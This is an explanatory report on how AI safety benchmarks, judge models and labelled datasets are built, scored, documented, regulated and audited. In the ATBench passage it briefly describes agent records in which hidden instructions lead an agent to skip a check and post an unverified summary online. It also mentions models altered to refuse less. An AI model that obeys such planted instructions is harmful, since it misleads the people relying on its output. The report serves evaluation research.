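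They also found that JailbreakBench's scorer gave the steadiest results across prompt sets, which they attribute to its strict rule. But a steady scorer isn't necessarily accurate. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer would also look very steady, because it gave rates near 100% whatever the prompts.

### An old toxicity score in a new benchmark

Scorers disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts, with an average standard deviation of 19.7 points, and least on StrongREJECT's, at 10.7. Khan and Hadfield-Menell trace this difference to how each benchmark's makers selected its prompts.

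For HarmEval, described in *SafeInfer*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 550 questions in 11 categories, based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They had GPT-4 check that each question was harmful, then kept only those that Perspective API scored at 0.7 or higher for toxicity.

Jigsaw built Perspective to find comments that might drive people out of a discussion, and dangerous questions may not resemble such comments. "Could you help me find out where my former wife lives now?" is polite and would probably get a low score, even if the man asking is under a court order to stay away from her. A crude question about an ethnic group would probably get a high score, although a model could answer it with a harmless correction. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, the filter selected questions for their toxic form, and the responses often fell into a grey area where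 scorers apply different rules. StrongREJECT's makers had instead looked for questions with specific, checkable answers.

If this explanation is right, judgements about rude online comments have affected how safe a model appears when it answers questions about fraud or surveillance. Someone who uses only HarmEval's prompts, with a new judge and a carefully written rubric, would still inherit that effect.

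Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not test the explanation directly. They compared only five prompt sets, which differ in many ways besides the use of Perspective. A better test would restore the questions the filter removed and see whether scorers agree more about responses to them. The GPT-4 check may also have let in unclear questions. GPT-4 had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a question met ethical standards or raised ethical concerns, so a "Yes" could have meant either.

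### Models that change places

A buyer comparing the safety of two models may not care about the exact rates, as long as every benchmark ranks the models in the same order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the rankings were consistent only at the extremes. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the versions altered to refuse less were always among the four least safe.

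The order of the middle-ranked models depended on the combination of prompts and scorer. A finance model from WiroAI moved across nine rank positions, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. A bank or hospital choosing between specialised models could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two respectable benchmarks.

### Do benchmarks agree about particular harms?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell next used the multitrait-multimethod test, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in psychology in 1959. Suppose two teachers each rank the same pupils in mathematics and in singing. If the rankings reflect ability in mathematics, the two teachers' mathematics rankings should be more alike than one teacher's mathematics and singing rankings. If they aren't, the results may depend more on the teacher than on the subject.

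In the safety study, benchmarks score models on categories of harm, much as teachers grade pupils in different subjects. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
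| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four categories pass the test, and three of them pass by less than 0.01. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so these narrow passes can't be distinguished from the narrow failures below them. The high values in the last column suggest that a model that helps with one kind of harm usually helps with others. The benchmarks may therefore agree about fraud because they all measure this general tendency, rather than anything specific to fraud.

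The last three categories fail by much more. A model that looks good on privacy in one benchmark may look bad on privacy in another, so the shared category name is misleading. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, and two "privacy" sections may contain quite different requests. The test cannot separate the effect of different requests from disagreement between scorers.

The researchers also read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most. One prompt was about how a person might react to learning that someone had collected their travel history without consent, and scorers differed on whether reflecting on this was unsafe. When users asked how "I could" obtain personal details, some scorers considered the stated intention, while others considered only the detail in the response. Some also objected when a model refused a request but still explained the subject. Better judge models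 would not settle these disagreements, because people would first have to decide what they want a chatbot to do.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated each scorer as a unit, so they could not tell whether the judge model, the rubric or the threshold mattered most. Zhang varied only the wording of the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to HarmBench under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. It judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the version.

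The phrasing of the instructions made more difference than whether they asked the judge to assess each claim in a response separately or give one overall verdict. Among versions with the same structure, DeepSeek's rate still varied by up to 20.1 points. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of four kinds of instruction, and for five of the six models the third wording gave the highest rate in every kind. In the instructions that gave the judge a persona, the third wording called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" and the first called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

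Most of the instability comes from the copyright category, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions. It varied by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Since copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, it could move the overall rate by about 9.9 points, compared with at most 2.7 for the other six categories together. The judge's wording mattered so much partly because HarmBench includes so many requests about copyright, where harm is debatable, as with paraphrases of protected texts.

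Zhang also found that the middle of the ranking was unstable, though DeepSeek was reliably the least safe of the six models. Zhang describes the top place as equally secure, but the reported figures show MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 swapping places in about half of the statistical resamples. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which version of the instructions was right.

### What larger studies found about validity

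A benchmark has construct validity if its scores reflect the concept it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, giving "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% of papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

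The review found that 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some items from earlier ones. Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, to show how this can mislead. The exam's writers chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not show that a model can handle harder arithmetic. Similarly, a rule for selecting safety prompts, such as HarmEval's toxicity filter, may not suit the next use even though it made sense to the original makers. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who adapts a dataset report its known weaknesses, explain each change and compare results on the old and new versions.

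The review covers all kinds of benchmark, only 8.1% of them about alignment, and it assesses what papers reported without running the tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked them differently. For refusal and bias, some pairs of rankings had correlations near or below zero.

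This looks worse than Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results for fraud or malware, but the two studies are compatible. Khan and Hadfield-Menell chose benchmarks whose categories came from a common source, and they included models altered to refuse less, which any scorer can easily identify. Desai and colleagues also warn that weak correlations do not prove that a benchmark is badly made, because a word like "bias" covers several things that need not correlate.

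Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's scoring format was a better predictor of which other benchmarks it agreed with than the concept it tested. In a statistical model that included both, a shared format had about twice the effect of a shared concept. When they classified scoring formats only by whether they used a judge model, a shared concept no longer helped to predict agreement.

BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how a benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests. One question describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also just reason badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were more like their rankings on reasoning tests than their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that a BBQ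 score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a company could appear to reduce bias by improving its model's reasoning.

Answer format also affects BBQ scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on the same questions with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, safety scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The two formats also needed different scorers, so the gaps reflect the whole test procedure rather than a change in the models.

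Gringras also checked how the results would have changed if a search for key phrases, rather than a judge model, had identified refusals. Four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated. Chehbouni and colleagues used this kind of search to test models trained on HH-RLHF, which is another reason to treat their exact refusal rates with caution.

Some people want to combine several benchmarks into one safety score. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That range runs from useless to very good, so we can't tell from these data whether the idea works. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to evaluate powerful models but don't say what makes an evaluation valid. A developer can therefore choose the prompts, scorer and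 threshold behind its safety claim.

### Why researchers adopt some benchmarks

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for factors associated with the success of 31 safety benchmarks released between late 2022 and late 2024. They measured success by citations per day because there is no record of how often people run a benchmark.

Benchmarks tended to have more citations when their most prominent author had a higher h-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a researcher's work (correlation 0.71). Benchmarks with code that ran also had more citations than those without public code. Standard measures of how well the code was written and maintained had no significant relationship with citations.

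These are only correlations. Well-known researchers may attract attention because of their names, or they may make more useful benchmarks. The study does show that a benchmark can spread for reasons unrelated to the quality of its labels, much as Perspective did. But Chu and colleagues did not assess whether the prompts and scorers were valid, so we can't conclude from their study that researchers ignore validity.

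The study also found that only 39% of the benchmarks came with code that ran without changes. Chu and colleagues say the other 61% require modifications, but by their own counts this includes 23% with no code and 10% that the testers could not get to work. That leaves about 29% that ran after repairs. Two teams that repair the same benchmark differently may publish results from two different tests under one name, which makes the results hard to compare.

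### Benchmarks that label actions right or wrong

The benchmarks discussed so far test whether a model's response is harmful. Others test the model's moral judgements by comparing its answers with fixed labels. The scorer only checks whether the two match, so the value choices are in the labels.

ETHICS is one of the best-known examples. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). For everyday morality, crowd workers wrote pairs of short stories in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one but not the other. Other workers relabelled the examples, and the researchers discarded any with low agreement. The researchers also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, keeping only stories with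 at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out moral dilemmas and divisive subjects such as mercy killing. They also assumed ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

The tasks in ETHICS that are named after moral theories are much simpler than the theories themselves. Utilitarianism counts everyone's well-being, but in the utilitarianism section, workers ranked events by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, from the viewpoint of a typical American. A thief may well enjoy an evening paid for with a stolen wallet, and a model could predict that enjoyment perfectly without considering the victim.

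The filter for agreement also depends on who does the labelling. Suppose that a tenth of a population thinks an act is fine and everyone else thinks it wrong. If five people drawn at random label it, the chance that all five call it wrong is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so the item would usually survive even a filter that demanded unanimity. If the pool contained nobody from that tenth, the item would always survive. The workers came from the United States, Canada and Britain. When Indian annotators took the everyday morality test, their answers matched the labels 93.9% of the time. This suggests that most of the judgements travel well, but the remaining 6.1% mixes cultural differences with ordinary mistakes, and the figure alone cannot separate them.

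### Can a dilemma have a correct answer?

Other researchers have used moral dilemmas as tests. The best known is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into its path. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes dilemmas as the most popular way to evaluate ethical machines. It acknowledges objections but predicts that the practice will continue because nobody has proposed another objective test.

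LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that it is impossible to benchmark whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark needs a ground truth, but philosophers designed moral dilemmas to expose conflicts between moral theories. In the trolley problem, some utilitarians would both divert the trolley and push a person in front of it, since one death is better than five. A follower of Kant would refuse to push, because that uses a person merely as a means. Whoever labels one answer "correct" is therefore taking a side in that conflict.

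One way round this is to ask the public. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, for instance the young or the old. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the answers describe what people say they want, which does not establish how a car ought to act. If a company advertised its car as more ethical because it matched the survey, the claim would be unfounded even if the match were perfect.

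LaCroix and Luccioni's more general objection is that treating labels of right and wrong as moral truths assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. Some philosophers reject this view, holding either that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, or that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni argue only that a benchmark's makers cannot take realism for granted, not that it is wrong.

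They add that even if moral facts exist, a fixed test cannot cover the rare situations where a bad decision does the most damage. This limit is serious, but it also applies to tests of brakes and medicines, and people still learn something from those.

ETHICS leaves out dilemmas and tests whether a model can predict moral judgements that most people share. This suggests a reply to the main objection, because the predictions can be checked against recorded judgements whether or not moral facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni consider a similar defence, that a vision system can learn to recognise unicorns although there are none. They reject the comparison because pictures of unicorns exist, but people's recorded judgements exist too.

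The reply works only for a modest claim. Developers learn something useful if a model fails to predict that nearly everyone condemns taking cash from a lost wallet. But success shows only that the model can predict common opinion, which it could do without being ethical. The objection applies when Hendrycks and colleagues go further, as they sometimes do, and describe the test as one of normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what people should do.

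Restricting the dataset to shared judgements also removes the cases in which a model most needs to recognise disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues built a separate set of about 1,000 stories that had split the voters, and tested whether a model's uncertainty could distinguish these from the clear cases. The three models they report scored 56%, 58% and 69%, where guessing gives 50%. These were early language models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The task does not require deciding who is right, so it could avoid much of the philosophical objection.

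Predicting moral judgements is also different from acting on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for appropriate reasons), and cites the worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *MoReBench* (2025) tries to get closer to measuring competence by scoring a model's reasoning in 1,000 scenarios instead of its verdicts. The scoring uses more than 23,000 criteria written by people, so its labels record their views of what good moral reasoning should include.

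## What dataset documentation records and what it leaves out

Anyone who reuses a labelled dataset needs to know who made the labels and under what rules. Dataset creators can record this in several standard formats, but even a completed form may contain little about the value choices behind a label.

### What each format covers

Makers of electronic components publish datasheets describing how each part behaves and how to use it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes the same for data. Its more than fifty questions, grouped by stage, cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, how people should use it, and who maintains it. Creators also state who funded the work, whether they kept the raw data, and which tasks the dataset is unsuitable for. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read the questions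 before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. However, none of the questions cover who defined the categories or how the creators combined annotators' answers, so a team could answer all of them without mentioning that it settled disagreements by majority vote.

Bender and Friedman's data statements, also from 2018, are for language data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes them as covering language variety and speaker demographics. According to Gebru and colleagues, Bender and Friedman also suggest recording annotators' native language and social background. This record could show that people unfamiliar with African American English had labelled tweets written in it.

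Researchers at Google introduced data cards, which are shorter summaries for people working on a project. Hugging Face has its own version, the dataset card, with five recommended sections. One has an entry for annotation, and another covers social impact, biases and limitations.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) is a format for documenting crowdsourced annotation, and it reveals the most about labels. Dataset creators give annotators' exact instructions and pay, say whose perspectives they favoured or excluded, and explain how individual answers relate to the final labels. The paper's example is an imaginary team that collects toxicity ratings for 20,000 tweets. The team chooses annotators who have experienced online harassment, and admits that the annotators saw each tweet without the surrounding conversation. Its definition of toxicity is close to Jigsaw's, and the only reason it gives is that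 it wanted to match existing research, so a reader can't tell whether the definition suits the new dataset. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) used the format for a real dataset, completing the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* for a Sony dataset in which annotators reported features such as skin tone and hair type.

These formats produce mainly prose, which is hard for software to search or compare. Croissant, a format from the consortium MLCommons, puts the information in fixed fields instead. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added fields for responsible AI in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 fields in the current version, 20 of them about responsible AI. These include the annotation method, the number of annotations per item, annotators' demographics, any models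 that helped with labelling, and known biases. None specifically records who defined the categories.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required the responsible AI fields for datasets submitted in 2026. Its *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* also prompts creators to list the tasks their dataset was not designed for and the conditions under which they expect it to fail.

### One dataset described twice

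Suppose a company releases 12,000 chatbot replies, each labelled harmful or harmless. Its staff could fill in the same four entries in two ways:

| Entry | A version that hides the choices | A version that shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined harm | "We followed industry best practice." | "Three of our policy staff wrote the definition. A reply is harmful if it helps someone break our usage policy. Insults do not count." |
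| Who labelled | "Trained annotators labelled the data." | "Nine contractors in Manila, aged 21 to 34, labelled the data. We dismissed two others who often disagreed with the group." |
| How we broke ties | "We aggregated the labels to ensure quality." | "Four people judged each reply. We labelled a two–two split harmful, which decided 1,140 replies. All individual answers are in the download." |
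| Unsuitable uses | "Users should exercise caution." | "Do not use this to measure hate speech or to test medical chatbots. Our rules count any drug dose as harmful." |

The second version lets a later user work out how much the tie rule matters. If 3,600 replies, or 30% of the dataset, are labelled "harmful", counting ties as harmless would leave 2,460, or 20.5%. In that case, the staff's rule for ties produced almost a third of the harmful labels.

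The second version also discloses that the company dismissed dissenters, which makes high agreement among the remaining nine less reassuring. Both versions would still get a full score on a check that only tests whether each entry contains text.

### What creators write down

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, the most recent study of the whole Hugging Face site, reports that only 30.9% of the datasets there in March 2023 had a documentation card with any text. These datasets accounted for 95% of downloads, so someone who chose a popular dataset would usually find a card.

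Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded documented datasets, 86% had some text in all five recommended sections. But the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of their text, compared with 36.2% for the general description and 33.6% for the structure of the data. The site has grown a great deal since then, so these figures may have changed. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in its own collection of data cards, which cover technical details well but include much less about privacy, law and limitations.

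Other researchers have checked whether documentation contains specific facts, rather than whether its sections were filled in. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) read the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four sites, for *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The model agreed with carefully checked human labels about as often as two people agreed with each other. Arda and colleagues had people check what 102 dataset papers reported.

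| Study | Commonly reported | Less often reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rondina and colleagues (download pages) | Earlier uses of the dataset, 95% | How creators sampled, cleaned or labelled it, 39%; unsuitable uses, 2% |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues (annotation tasks) | How researchers recruited annotators, 90% | Released guidelines, 34%; annotators' training, 19% |
| Arda and colleagues (dataset papers) | Limitations, 95%; annotation method, 93% | Annotations per item, 57%; annotators' demographics, 43% |

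The rates are not directly comparable, partly because papers have more room than download pages. They probably also overstate how well datasets are documented, since two of the studies favoured popular datasets and the other selected papers that mentioned annotation in the title or abstract. Arda and colleagues also used a model, with no human reader, to analyse a further 500 papers, and found that 30% reported annotators' demographics. Even that is well above the share that Scheuerman and colleagues found for image datasets, although the samples differ too much to prove that documentation has improved.

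Kunilovskaya and colleagues expected better reporting for subjects such as hate speech, where annotators' backgrounds can affect the labels. Papers on these subjects mentioned demographics somewhat more often, but their reporting was no more complete overall. Researchers also reported less when using annotators to evaluate a model's output than when using them to build a dataset. This affects safety research directly because people's ratings of model output are often the evidence that a filter or judge model works.

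### Evidence that documentation makes a difference

Creators seem to record more when a website prompts them for it. Rondina and colleagues found a licence or terms of use for every dataset they checked on OpenML and the UC Irvine repository, whose standard forms have a place for this, but for only 48% on Hugging Face. A checklist alone may have less effect. In 2022, Association for Computational Linguistics conferences introduced one with questions for authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate improvement in reporting, and the earlier upward trend flattened afterwards. They caution that a similar NeurIPS checklist from 2021 may already have had some effect, so the comparison does not show that checklists are useless.

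There is much less evidence about later users. Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021) is one of the few experiments. Boyd gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they used it. The 11 who also had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and people who notice a problem may still use the dataset. The high download numbers of documented datasets on Hugging Face don't establish that documentation affects which datasets people choose, because creators may document datasets more carefully when many people use them.

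*From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on documentation tools. It found that the people who proposed such tools rarely tested whether the tools made creators more reflective or helped users judge a dataset. Only two of 51 proposed tools incorporated suggestions from their intended users. Documentation can also be slow to complete; one study put the time needed for an IBM factsheet, a related format for AI services, at six to 24 hours.

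*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet for every training dataset they add to their registries. The rule is reasonable because it makes dataset creators record facts that might otherwise be lost, but there is little evidence so far that it would produce safer models.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers labels. Article 10 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to manage their training, validation and test data properly. This includes design choices, the origin of the data, and preparation such as annotation and labelling. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. An annex lists datasheets and labelling procedures among the technical documentation that providers must keep for the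 authorities.

These duties do not give the public access to the records. They also don't apply to a toxicity dataset that researchers release on its own, although a company that trains a high-risk system on it would have to account for its labels. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, so the current version of the Act may give a later date.

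Under a separate duty, companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU, such as those behind chatbots, have had to publish a summary of its training content since August 2025. For models already on the market by then, they have until August 2027. The Commission's template organises the summary by source, such as public datasets, licensed material and scraped websites. A company could therefore name a preference dataset without explaining who chose the "harmless" responses or what they meant by harm.

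American documentation rules vary by state. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues report that California requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation on the composition, origin and processing of their training data. The law, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a description of the types of labels in labelled datasets. A list of label names would show that a dataset has a "toxic" category, but not what annotators counted as toxic. The review also says that Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, specifically mentions data cards for high-risk systems. Colorado's legislators have since postponed that law.

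### Why a completed form can mislead

Creators cannot document an assumption they have not noticed. If everyone on a team thinks that swearing is harmful, they may not think to record that view as a choice. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners struggled to see how the documentation questions related to responsible AI, or to work out what an outsider would need to know. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators cannot foresee every use of their data. They also say that a datasheet does not prove that labels measure the intended construct, though it may contain enough information to show that the labels don't.

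Some omissions are deliberate. When Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions at two technology companies, teams tended to avoid the section on legal and ethical matters. The researchers then moved those questions into the sections on each stage of the work and, on lawyers' advice, replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. They warn that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk, which gives it a reason to prefer vague answers.

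Information also gets lost while a dataset is being made and when others build on it. Orr and Crawford (2024), who interviewed 18 dataset creators for *Building Better Datasets*, note that when many people each do part of the work, no one can vouch for all of it. People who build on the dataset then have to pass the record along. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated lists of what went into models on Hugging Face. Only 39% of the lists included any information about datasets, rising to 65% for models whose page linked to a paper.

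Errors in documentation can persist because few people check it. None of the 100 download pages that Rondina and colleagues read listed corrections or explained what would happen to older versions of the dataset. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) warns that outdated documentation can cause harm because people make decisions based on it.

Language models can now draft documentation from a dataset's paper, which saves time but introduces a new source of error. Arda and colleagues found that models tended to fill in fields even when the paper did not contain the information. Human review only partly solves this. In the main study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the entries and people corrected them. When the researchers repeated the process for ten papers with drafts by GPT-5.4, the choice of drafting model strongly affected which one appeared accurate:

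| Model tested | Score against corrected Claude drafts | Score against corrected GPT-5.4 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Each model scored much better against records based on its own drafts, so the reviewers must have left much of those drafts unchanged. A dataset creator who approves a plausible draft may likewise end up with a description of how annotation usually works instead of what the team did. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automating datasheets because creators who don't answer the questions themselves lose the chance to reflect on their choices.

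### The value of a partial record

Incomplete documentation can still make a later audit possible. Onuoha and colleagues, for example, could trace TukaBench's prompts back to English because its creators had described their methods. Even a false entry can help if it is specific enough to check, unlike "trained annotators labelled the data". If the company with 12,000 chatbot replies states that four people judged each one, an auditor can count the judgments in the download and find that some replies had only two.

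Dataset creators who have time to document only a few things should start with facts that nobody else could reconstruct. Anyone with the files can count the items and work out their structure, which takes up a third of the text on popular Hugging Face cards. But the annotators' instructions, their individual answers and the reasons for the label definitions may be impossible to recover once the annotators and the team have moved on.

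## Auditing, relabelling and withdrawing existing datasets

Researchers who want to reuse a poorly documented dataset can still audit it. A dataset audit is a systematic check of what a dataset contains, how people made it and how it affects models trained or tested on it. They may then keep the labels, change some of them or stop using the dataset.

### How to audit a dataset before reusing it

A research group could follow five steps:

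1. Trace the items and labels back to the people who first produced them. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* also suggests looking through data repositories and data journalism for earlier uses. Tracing can reveal that two datasets contain the same items, as with the Swahili tweets, but not whether the labels are any good.
2. Read a random sample. This can reveal faults that nobody thought to search for, such as the scarcity of good refusals in HH-RLHF. Rare faults are easy to miss. If 0.5% of items have a fault, a sample of 200 will contain none of them about 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰).
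3. Ask different annotators to label the sample without seeing the old labels. If they follow the original instructions, their disagreements point to mistakes or vague rules. If they come from a different background, they may see harms that the first group overlooked. Disagreement alone does not show who is right, and both groups may share a blind spot.
4. Retrain the model, or rescore its output, under another labelling that a reasonable person could defend. This tests whether the choice of labels affects the study's conclusion, but only for the alternatives the team thinks of.
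5. Report how far the conclusion moves under every labelling tried, including any that overturns it.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) includes a check of the fourth kind. The researchers used one language model to sort other models' output by subject, then had two more models relabel 32,768 items (12.8% of the total) and found the same general trends. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on which of the three models did the labelling, but weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the three models could make the same mistake and the researchers had only roughly inspected about 200 labels.

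### A safety gain that depends on the labels

A single relabelling may not be enough. In an invented example, a team trains a chatbot to be safer and gives the same 1,000 risky requests to the old and new versions. The team labels the responses using a rule from an older dataset, which counts a response as harmful if it contains dangerous details without a warning. By this rule, the old version gives 200 harmful responses and the new version gives 120.

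An auditor asks new annotators to apply the same rule. The annotators find that eight of the old version's "harmful" responses and three of the new version's contain no dangerous details, which hardly affects the result. The auditor then tries a rule that makes no exception for warnings. Under this rule, another 10 responses from the old version and another 90 from the new one count as harmful.

| Labelling | Old version | New version | Change (percentage points) |
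|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited labels | 20.0% | 12.0% | −8.0 |
| Same rule, new annotators | 19.2% | 11.7% | −7.5 |
| No exception for warnings | 20.2% | 20.7% | +0.5 |

The training had mostly taught the chatbot to add warnings. Both rules are defensible, because a warning may protect someone who asks which cleaning products to mix but will not stop a poisoner. The team can still say that the new version less often gives dangerous details without a warning, but not that it gives fewer dangerous details.

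The last two labellings disagree on 100 of the 2,000 responses. Of those 100, 90 come from the new version, and they account for the entire gain, even though most researchers would consider 95% agreement excellent. An auditor therefore needs to know which labels changed, as well as how many.

### Two recent reviews of labels

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, tested a classifier on HateXplain's three categories. The classifier's answer differed from the label for 597 of 1,922 posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these posts and judged that the label was the problem in 335. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target, and the boundary between "offensive" and "hate speech" was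 inconsistent.

When Eilertsen and colleagues left the 335 posts out of the test, the classifier's macro-F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796. Removing apparent errors raises a score whatever the reason for removing them, so the rise is not evidence that the labels were wrong. Deleting 335 of the 597 apparent errors at random would also have raised the share of correct answers, from 69% (1,325 of 1,922) to 83% (1,325 of 1,587).

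The review also left out the 1,325 posts for which the classifier's output matched the label. The classifier was trained on labels from the same dataset, so it may have reproduced some of the errors in them. A better review would include some of these posts and hide both the label and the classifier's output from the reviewers. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 335 cases may be legitimate disagreements, and that the higher score is not comparable with other researchers' results on the full test.

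A more thorough review covered every item in a benchmark. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, used language models to generate 1,000 records of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools. Each record is labelled safe or unsafe, and unsafe records also have labels for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. Five of the researchers checked the whole set before release, with two reviewing each record and a third settling any disagreement.

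| Label | Labels changed | Share of records with that label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 5 | 0.5% |
| Risk source | 64 | 13% |
| Failure mode | 67 | 13% |
| Real-world harm | 34 | 7% |

About a quarter of the unsafe records had at least one of the three further labels changed. The verdicts may have needed so few changes because the researchers had planned each record to be safe or unsafe and had already filtered out implausible records.

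In a separate check, three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe records from scratch. Their answers matched the reviewed labels 85% of the time for risk source and for harm, but only 67% of the time for failure mode. The students therefore chose a different failure mode in about a third of cases, whereas the reviewers had changed it in only 13%. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers accepted any label that seemed reasonable, and several labels often seemed reasonable for the same record. In one record, for example, hidden instructions lead an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary online. Three of the 14 failure modes could fit: improper tool use (which includes trusting a tool's output without checking it), leaving out a required step, and providing unverified information.

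The best model identified the failure mode 16.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the students, so the ambiguity alone does not explain the models' low scores.

### Correcting a mistake or replacing a judgement

Relabelling corrects a mistake if the new label follows from the original rules and the facts of the item. In ATBench, an agent that receives a malicious instruction and refuses it has behaved safely. If such a record is labelled "unsafe", the refusal shows that the label is wrong, and the original annotator would presumably agree. But if a reviewer changes a label from "leaving out a required step" to "improper tool use", the original annotator may have good reasons for the first label. The benchmark allows only one failure mode per record, so the reviewer may have replaced one reasonable label with another.

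The 335 cases in HateXplain include both labelling errors and differences over where to draw the line between categories, so the total is not an error count. A "normal" label on a post that attacks an ethnic group is probably a mistake, but moving a post from "offensive" to "hate speech" may just apply a different boundary from the one the first annotators used.

Careless annotators usually make mistakes in both directions, so if a review changes nearly all the disputed labels in one direction, the reviewers probably applied a different rule, or the original procedure had a consistent fault. Reviewers can find out which by asking new annotators to apply the original instructions to the disputed items. They should also publish each new label with the old one and the reason for the change, so that later users can reverse the changes they disagree with.

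### Relabelling with language models

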